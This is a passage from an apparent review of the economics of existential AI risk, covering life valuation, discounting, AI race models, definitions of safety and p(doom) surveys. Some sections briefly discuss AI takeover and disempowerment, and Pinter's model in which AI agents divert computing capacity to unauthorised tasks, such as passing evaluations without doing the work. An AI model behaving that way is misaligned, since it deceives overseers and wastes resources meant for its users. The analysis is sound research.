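Sterility is harmless if only present lives count, and almost as bad as extinction on the undiscounted total view. The last two events also switch order between these views. An analyst who counts only present lives is therefore pricing mass death, and should describe the estimate that way. To value the destruction of humanity's potential, an analyst has to count future people in some way.

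The choice can also determine whether the technology is worth building at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today can expect to live about another 40 years. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 per cent.

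Like Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, this calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Many would reject a plan to kill nearly everyone so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety work would halve that risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today can expect about 1,120 more years if the launch goes ahead now and about 990 if it is delayed, because more than a fifth of them would die during the delay. A person-affecting planner would therefore launch now. A planner who takes the total view and expects a long future would wait, despite agreeing on every fact and probability, because ten years hardly matter on that view and waiting raises the chance of reaching that future from 80 to 90 per cent.

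Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He leaves the impersonal view, which includes possible future people, for later work. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### What discounting does to the loss

The discount rate can matter as much as the choice of whose welfare counts. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that people with log utility and 30 per cent growth would give up 92 per cent of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction in a hundred years if the discount rate is 3 per cent. At 5 per cent they would give up only 27 per cent, because utility a century away counts about one-seventh as much as it does at 3 per cent.

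Discounting also lowers Bostrom's highest acceptable risk, from 97 per cent to 44 per cent with a discount rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, raising life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years increases the present value of remaining life only from 18 to 33 years. Most of the added years are too far in the future to count for much, while the risk of immediate death is not discounted.

People's own behaviour doesn't settle which discount rate to use. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) cite a review of experiments in which individuals discounted the future by an average of 33 per cent a year, while economists' models of whole economies usually use about 5 per cent. At 33 per cent, a catastrophe ten years away would count for only 6 per cent as much as one today. Many philosophers think a government should not discount welfare merely because it comes later, but should discount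 for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it.

Growiec and Prettner's paper is about that chance. A selfish person with a 1 per cent yearly risk of individual death and a 1 per cent yearly risk of dying in an extinction discounts the future at about 2 per cent. If births balance deaths, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts it at only 1 per cent, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

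Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction have less reason to invest in preventing it. If the yearly risk rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the person who cares about descendants cuts the weight they give to welfare in 100 years from 90 to 37 per cent. All long-term projects, including prevention, then look less attractive.

They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, which are the measures that a cost-benefit analysis of AI safety evaluates. Suppose other reasons for discounting add 2 per cent a year, and a measure removes the whole extinction risk for one year. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the measure is worth about 0.05 years of humanity's welfare. If it is 1 per cent, the measure is worth about 0.33 years. The incentive to act therefore rises nearly sevenfold when the danger rises tenfold. It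 rises less than the danger because humanity may still die out in a later year. The paradox applies better to investments such as slow-growing forests, which benefit people only if something else keeps humanity alive.

### Losses without a limit

Some calculations give a loss with no upper limit. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman presented what he called the *dismal theorem*. If the probability of ever worse outcomes shrinks slowly (a "fat tail") and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, then the expected value of an extra dollar in the future can be infinite. Society should then apparently give up almost anything today to provide that dollar.

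For example, suppose consumption will most likely stay at today's level, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it falls below a tenth of today's level, a 0.001 per cent chance that it falls below a thousandth, and so on in proportion. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on a tenth of today's consumption, and a million times as much to someone living on a thousandth. As the possible falls in consumption get larger, the value of a dollar therefore grows faster than their probability shrinks.

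The result then depends on how poor a person can become before dying, after which a dollar has no value to them. If people die when consumption falls below a tenth of today's level, a guaranteed future dollar is worth $1.08 today, ignoring discounting. If they can survive on a thousandth, it is worth about $11, and if they can survive on a millionth, about $10,000. If there is no minimum, the dollar's value has no upper limit. In Jones's calibration, life at a seventh of today's consumption is as bad as death, and using that as the minimum gives $1.05.

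The theorem therefore concerns survivors in almost total destitution, not extinction. In Jones's model, everyone's death is a finite loss. Weitzman knew that putting a finite value on civilisation would remove the infinity, and he did so in his analysis. He argued that the answer can then depend heavily on this value, which is very difficult to estimate.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, given how risk-averse people are, and the value of an extra dollar must have no ceiling. Taken literally, the same reasoning implies that society should pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of any disaster that might leave people with nothing. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an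 extra dollar does have a ceiling, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one when the thin tail makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. He also pointed out that society faces several potential catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each.

These replies avoid the infinite result, but a finite value can still produce extreme answers. If only present lives count, everyone's death costs about 180 years of consumption, and removing a one-in-a-million risk of it is worth 0.018 per cent of a year's consumption. If 8 trillion future people count equally, the same reduction is worth 18 per cent of a year's consumption. With 8 quadrillion, it is worth 180 years' consumption, which is more than anyone could pay. Analysts who include future people should therefore report how many they count, and check whether the recommendation depends on a probability too small to estimate.

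### Conclusions that do not depend on the valuation

All of these valuations support a safety measure that saves present lives cheaply and has no serious side effects. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and lowers the chance that everyone dies in the next ten years by 1 in 100,000. It would prevent an expected 3,400 American deaths at about $3 million each, well below the $10 million that the US government uses to value preventing a death. Counting foreigners or future generations strengthens the case, unless the analyst expects future lives to be bad on balance.

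They disagree about how much more to spend once the cheap measures run out. Jones's own variations range from 6 to 30 per cent of GDP, and correcting the units would bring the baseline down to zero. They also disagree about whether to delay AI. The same delay may look wasteful if only present lives count and essential if future lives count too, so a paper that recommends a date or a pause should show the result under both assumptions.

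The value of a statistical life measures what people pay to avoid dying, so it does not help in valuing disempowerment. To price a future in which everyone lives comfortably under machines they can't overrule, economists would have to ask people what they would give up to stay in control. They would also have to work out what future generations would give up, since those generations would live with the result but can't be surveyed.

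## Saying what safety measures

The calculations in the previous section compare the value of a loss with the price of "safety". Authors use that word for at least four things: the probability that no disaster occurs, the spending that raises this probability, compliance with precautions, and the absence of harm in general.

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a year on safety and takes every precaution its regulator requires. Last year its chatbot gave bad medical advice that killed 20 people, and its next model has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The company would rate highly if safety were measured by spending or compliance. A count of harms would include the 20 deaths, and the probability of avoiding extinction would be 95 per cent. None of these measures can be worked out from the others, and only the last can be used directly in a growth model as a chance of survival.

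### A probability that falls in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as the probability that the winning team's AI works rather than causing a disaster. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

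A team's utility is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e *enmity*. It ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The simplest version is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and it has now added ε to the risk that its own AI fails. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

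s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams would be better off if both chose total safety, since each would still win half the time with no risk of disaster. But neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

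Matters are worse when every team's capability is public. The strongest team always wins, but it has to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and e is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would, because a small chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain.

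The table applies the formulas to several races and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Highest capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk falls when capability matters more than corner-cutting (a higher μ) and when teams care less about losing. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

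The result about information depends on the model's details. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a highly competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Because s is a probability, an economist can use 1 − s directly as the risk of disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the disaster as existential, but they point out that the model would also fit one from which society recovers, as long as every firm's payoff falls to zero. A government ban on the technology could reduce payoffs to zero in this way.

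The choice between these readings also changes the numbers. If the disaster is a ban, a company's owners may find losing to a rival just as bad, since they earn nothing either way, and e is close to 1. If the disaster kills the owners, e should be much lower, because most people would rather lose a race than die. With two teams, public capabilities and μ at 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67 to 10 per cent. An analyst who derives the 67 per cent from commercial rivalry cannot treat it as a risk of extinction unless the owners didn't believe their AI could kill them, and so raced as if bankruptcy were the worst possible outcome.

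### Safety that developers buy

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it causes no disaster, so the probability that it causes no disaster is s/(1 + s). A developer with s = 9 has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster. Odds have no upper limit, so a developer can always buy more safety without this probability ever reaching 1.

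Jensen and colleagues consider two ways of combining the developers' choices. If each developer can cause the disaster independently, the chance of avoiding it is the product of their separate chances. For three developers with s = 9, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. If only the winner can cause the disaster, the chance of avoiding it is 90 per cent whoever wins. The risk is therefore 27 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, although each developer's level of safety is the same in both.

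An analyst can choose between the two only after saying which disaster the economic model covers. A terrorist could design a virus using any developer's AI, even if that developer lost the race, but a permanent takeover by the first superintelligent AI could come only from the winner's system.

The choice also affects which developers a government should worry about. Suppose two careful developers each have a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, while a careless one has a 50 per cent chance and is only 2 per cent likely to win. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the overall chance of avoiding one is 89 per cent, and the careless developer hardly affects it. If any developer can cause one, the chance is 41 per cent, and persuading the careless developer to match the others would raise it to 73 per cent.

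Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the developers' failures are independent. If all three rely on the same flawed training method, they may fail together. In the extreme case, either all three cause a disaster or none does, so with s = 9 for each, their joint safety is 90 per cent rather than 73 per cent.

Treating safety as a purchase lets an economist study how prices and subsidies affect it. A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, because the developer may spend it on racing. But a very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rivals. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often reduces safety.

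Each developer in the model weighs the prize against its own loss from a disaster, which may be far smaller than humanity's. An economist can therefore use the model to work out how a subsidy changes the probability of disaster, but has to value humanity's loss separately to decide how large a subsidy is worth paying.

### Safety as following the rules

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of a race model that The Anh Han and colleagues proposed. In each round, a developer either follows precautions (SAFE), which costs money, or ignores them (UNSAFE), which is free and faster. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and developers who tie share it. If the winners ignored every precaution, there is some probability that a disaster takes away everything they gained. Developers tend to copy strategies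 that have earned others more, and the model tracks how many end up playing UNSAFE.

Suppose ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that other income hardly matters. Two UNSAFE developers then earn 1.5 times as much per round as two SAFE ones, unless there is a disaster. On average they earn more if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which means a risk below 33 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would do better if all played SAFE, but UNSAFE spreads anyway because it wins against SAFE. Cimpeanu and colleagues see a need for regulation in that range. Below 33 per cent, they class UNSAFE as the better outcome for the group.

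A 30 per cent chance of disaster counts as acceptable here because only the risk-takers are harmed by it, and even a direct competitor that followed the precautions keeps its income. This could describe a scandal that ruins a careless company, but not extinction, which would also kill the careful developers and everyone who wasn't racing. If the disaster also cost outsiders 100 times the value of the prize, UNSAFE would be better for society only at a risk below about 0.3 per cent.

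Cimpeanu and colleagues also vary who competes with whom. The results barely change when every developer has the same number of rivals, but far fewer developers play UNSAFE when a few have many rivals and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore focus on the well-connected minority and let its behaviour spread.

This conclusion concerns how many developers obey the rules, which is a poor guide to existential risk unless the rules work. The model assumes that they work perfectly, since a developer who always plays SAFE never causes a disaster. If real precautions only reduced the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, full compliance would still leave a 20 per cent risk. Regulators can observe compliance, but economists need separate evidence of how much the precautions reduce the risk.

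### Safety as the absence of harm

The broadest meaning of "safety" comes from a debate about what the field of AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, a view they call the Safety Conception. These harms include biased hiring software and invasions of privacy as well as human extinction.

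Many researchers would agree with this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two trends in tension with it. Some researchers and organisations define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, which pushes work on bias or privacy to the margins. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes that people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether AI systems would seek power, or proposals to license the largest models.

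Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a concept of AI safety by whether it explains what unites the field and whether it helps reduce harm. They think that separating catastrophic harms from ordinary ones fails on both counts. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both appear in their training data. They also argue that the field will prevent more harm if it ranks projects by how much harm they prevent than if it rules some out from the start.

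A critic might worry that work on catastrophes would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, and would lose only its automatic priority, which they suspect it doesn't deserve.

Their reply depends on being able to compare harms. One project might prevent 100 deaths from faulty medical software, while another lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the second project saves 80 lives in expectation and ranks below the first. If 8 trillion future people also count, it saves about 80,000. The Safety Conception puts both projects in the same field, but researchers who disagree about whether to count future people will still disagree about which to fund.

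Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the usual engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI this meaning has widened to include milder harms, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice. They count existential risk, which some researchers regard as the core of AI safety, among the new kinds.

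Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the wider meaning is better overall. It encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have considered, but it also causes disputes over what the field is for. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the US agency for workplace safety to prevent discrimination and layoffs too.

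In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that adds psychological harm to the traditional list but leaves out systemic harms, because current safety methods cannot handle them. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) argues that the field is unlikely to make swift and lasting progress without a shared definition.

The compromise may suit an engineer who has to certify a product, but it could exclude gradual disempowerment, which is systemic and might never injure anyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition includes gradual disempowerment only if losing control is a harm. They place much of the work on power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because that work isn't naturally about reducing harm.

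People also disagree about how much risk a "safe" system may pose. The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. It calls an AGI safe if deploying it has at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Hardly anyone would accept that risk from a power station, but the post allows it because its author follows the view that even avoiding near-certain extinction will be very hard.

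To use the absence of harm in an economic model, an economist has to list the harms, weight each one and add them up. A lower total does not necessarily mean lower existential risk. If the company described at the start of this section fixed its chatbot, it would save 20 lives a year and have no harms on its record, but its next AI model would still have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### What a safety budget buys

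Spending is easier to measure than any of these. Jones's model of safety spending and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model both include a formula for how much risk a given sacrifice removes. Without such a formula, we can't infer how safe a company or country is from how much it has spent.

Jensen and colleagues' formula shows why the two can move in opposite directions:

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

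X is the computing power that a developer devotes to safety, p is the performance of its system, and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how much safety improves with extra computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Performance depends on the computing power devoted to it, raised to the power β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. A developer with s = 9 quadruples the computing power it devotes to safety and to performance. The extra safety work doubles s, but performance also doubles, which divides s by four. Overall, s falls to 4.5 and the chance that the developer causes a disaster rises from 10 to 18 per cent, although its safety budget has quadrupled and remains the same share of the total. In this situation, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power would make identical developers safer, even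 though they would buy less of it for safety. If θ were 0.5, the same expansion would cut the risk to about 7 per cent, so the safety budget alone is not enough to tell whether the risk has risen or fallen.

Some spending on safety also improves performance. A company that trains its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably may prevent some accidents, but it also gets a better product, which it can sell for riskier uses. Fearnley and Habli discuss the worry that companies may present general improvements in capability as progress on safety, which critics call *safetywashing*. An economist who counted all of this training as safety spending would overestimate how much the company spends on safety and might miss an increase in the danger.

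Safety can also improve without a larger budget. Bova and colleagues add to Armstrong's race a *windfall clause*, under which every firm promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In the race with two teams, public capabilities, and e and μ both equal to 1, the risk is 67 per cent. It falls to 45 per cent if both teams pledge half the prize and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The teams take more precautions because they now have less to lose if the other team wins.

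### When safety only delays failure

Safety work might increase the damage by keeping AI systems running until they are more dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she may die from a fall that would otherwise have broken a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

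- A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They exclude precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

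The conclusion depends on how fast AI's capacity for harm grows. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people now, and safety measures would postpone it by ten years. If the capacity for harm doubles every year, the postponed failure would kill about 10 million. The measures would then reduce expected deaths only if they also had a better than 99.9 per cent chance of preventing the failure altogether. If the capacity for harm grows by 10 per cent a year, the postponed failure would kill about 26,000, and a 62 per cent chance of preventing it would be enough.

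Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies into three groups. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that achieving it requires precise control, while causing harm does not. Even if AI increased protection and danger equally, a brief imbalance could cause a disaster.

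Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Holists look beyond the first failure and argue that AI's benefits before it fails may outweigh the harm, or that people may learn enough from a serious failure to prevent others. Cappelen and colleagues think these replies also face serious difficulties, but limiting the damage is a good answer wherever it can be done. The mitigators' reply also shows that the argument applies to only some safety measures.

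The argument also depends heavily on what "failure" means. Cappelen and colleagues suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It is fairly plausible that AI will eventually cause such an event. It is much less plausible that AI is certain to cause extinction, and an analyst who assumed so would have nothing left to estimate. If every failure did kill everyone, postponing it by ten years would give eight billion people up to ten more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues concede that further AI development makes a failure no worse once it would already kill everyone, although they add that AI might do worse than kill us. Their argument is therefore most worrying for measures that let AI advance from a stage where humanity would survive a failure to one where it would not.

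A company's accounts won't show whether a safety measure makes AI more or less powerful when it first fails, because they count both kinds as safety spending. If a company cancels a dangerous model because of a test it paid for, AI is probably less powerful when it first fails. If it pays for a patch that makes an unreliable model good enough to sell, AI may be more powerful by then.

### Safety in two market models from 2026

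Two papers from 2026 examine whether markets give companies enough reason to invest in safety, but neither defines safety in a way that covers existential catastrophe.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. It defines safety investment as the amount of safety-training data that the provider and the firms collect. More data lowers the cost of accidents, such as the damage to an agency's reputation when its chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. In a typical case, four times as much data might halve that cost.

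Tsoy finds that the competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits, while the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment. Armstrong and colleagues find that competition reduces safety, but the two results are compatible. In Tsoy's model, an agency that gives bad advice loses customers to its rivals, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster leaves no rival better off. Tsoy says the model covers lower-impact errors and not catastrophic risks, so it isn't evidence that the market will prevent extinction.

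Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, comes closer by measuring misalignment as the amount of computing capacity that AI agents divert to an unauthorised task. Firms in the model give agents this capacity, and the agents may divert some of it, for example to pass an evaluation without doing the intended work. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. If the probability of that loss is 10 per cent and it would destroy 30 per cent of output, people can expect to keep 97 per cent of their income on average.

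Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When the agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, this gives them a reason to divert less. But the risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because the loss would reduce profits but not the agents' reward for the unauthorised task.

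Pinter also lets firms pay for verification that makes their agents less inclined to divert capacity. Spending more on it may not make people better off, because if every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents again have more reason to divert capacity. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still help. The effect of a given amount of verification spending may therefore depend on what firms give up to pay for it.

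Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values to use in the model. Their central answers imply little diversion. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and it is weak evidence about misalignment because the alignment of such systems is in doubt.

Unlike Tsoy's accidents, the common loss affects everyone, but it is a loss of output. In a multi-period version of the model, saving gradually rebuilds the stock of AI capacity after the disaster, so the economy can recover. An economist would have to replace the lost output with a survival term to study extinction, and add a value for control to study disempowerment.

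## Stating a probability that matches the definition

Nearly every model in the earlier sections needs a probability of disaster, which economists usually take from a survey or an expert's public statement. An economist who uses such a figure also has to use the event, deadline and conditions it was estimated for.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said it was about 50 per cent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said it was 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

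Williams's estimate is seven times Hubinger's, but he may not be seven times as worried. If he also thought there was a 90 per cent chance of regulation that would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 7 per cent.

### How forecasters arrive at a number

Researchers who want honest forecasts often use a scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of rain and says 10 per cent expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Saying either 0 or 20 per cent would raise the expected penalty to 0.10.

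Penalizing inaccurate forecasts doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. A forecaster who cares only about the score does best by stating a probability of zero, since the forecast is scored only if humanity survives. With permanent disempowerment, the judges might still be alive, but they could not establish that the loss of control was permanent.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers to questions that would resolve too far in the future to score. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards agreement rather than accuracy. Most surveys ask for a number and offer no such reward.

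### What the surveys asked

Economists most often cite figures from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. In response to its general question, researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

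Other respondents saw one of two variants. One named human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause. The other kept the general wording but added "within the next 100 years", and was new in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, reports a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general question. When the researchers pooled the answers to all three wordings, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

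All three wordings combine extinction with disempowerment, so readers can't tell how much of an answer belongs to each. One researcher might expect a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 9 per cent chance of disempowerment, and another the reverse. Both would answer 10 per cent. In Jones's model the disaster kills everyone, so the probability used should be 1 per cent for the first researcher and 9 per cent for the second.

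The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament treated extinction and catastrophe as separate outcomes. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The participants included experts on each risk and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on short-term questions.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as about 3 per cent. That was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, so a reader who sees only the first figure misses a nearly eightfold disagreement.

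The Institute now runs a regular panel of experts. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Answers to that question include the earlier test case of a pandemic followed by full recovery, but exclude every takeover that leaves people alive.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, defining catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons.

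| Question | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general wording | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| The same survey, naming a cause | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | Median 10% |
| The same survey, with a date | The same as the general wording | 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts in 2024, general wording | The same as the general wording | None | Median 10% |
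| Tournament, extinction | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, catastrophe | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents the Delphi result alongside predictions that AI could kill everyone. But the harms that result covers can fall far short of extinction, since a million people are about one in 8,000 of humanity and $100 billion of damage need not kill anybody. NDTV also reports a single 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI, whereas the experts put 18 risks above 10 per cent each. The chance of at least one occurring would be above 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but could be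 little more than 10 per cent if they all occurred together or not at all.

When economists discuss "AI risk", they can mean financial risk rather than extinction. *AI Risks* (September 2026), an article from the Clark Center Forum, which is known for polling leading economists, defines P(doom) as the chance that AI leads to an extinction-level event. It then discusses overvalued shares and the roughly $800 billion that the largest technology companies may invest in 2026, and introduces a poll question about how worrying that boom is. Answers to that question could help an investor but would not supply a hazard rate for Jones's model.

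### When only the wording changes

AI Impacts gave its three wordings to different respondents in the same survey, so their answers show how much the wording matters. Extinction through human inability to control AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than the broader event. Yet the median estimate was 10 per cent for the narrower event and 5 per cent for the broader one, and the mean estimates were 19.4 and 16.2 per cent.

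Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. An economist who subtracted the narrower event's median from the broader event's to estimate the risk from the remaining causes, such as malicious use, would get minus 5 per cent.

Adding a 100-year deadline to the question left the median at 5 per cent and lowered the mean only from 16.2 to 14.4 per cent. Either the researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. The answers are consistent with both explanations, but only the first would justify treating an answer given without a deadline as the risk over the next century.

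Wording also affects estimates of when the danger might begin. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Machines that met the first description could presumably do every job, yet the answers are 56 years apart. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap.

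The choice of average also matters. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5 per cent, but the mean was more than three times as large because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly calls the 5 per cent a mean.

The effect of wording is harder to isolate when different groups answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of the general question before the event. The adapted question added the word "unimpeded", but the respondents had also chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the added word.

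AI Impacts' own sample isn't representative of the field either. In 2024, about 10 per cent of the researchers it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts draws its sample from published papers and these companies now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who led all four surveys argues that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

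*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question and got the same median as the researchers gave in 2024. The models probably learned from text that discussed the earlier surveys, so their agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that the figure is right.

### Turning the answer into a yearly hazard

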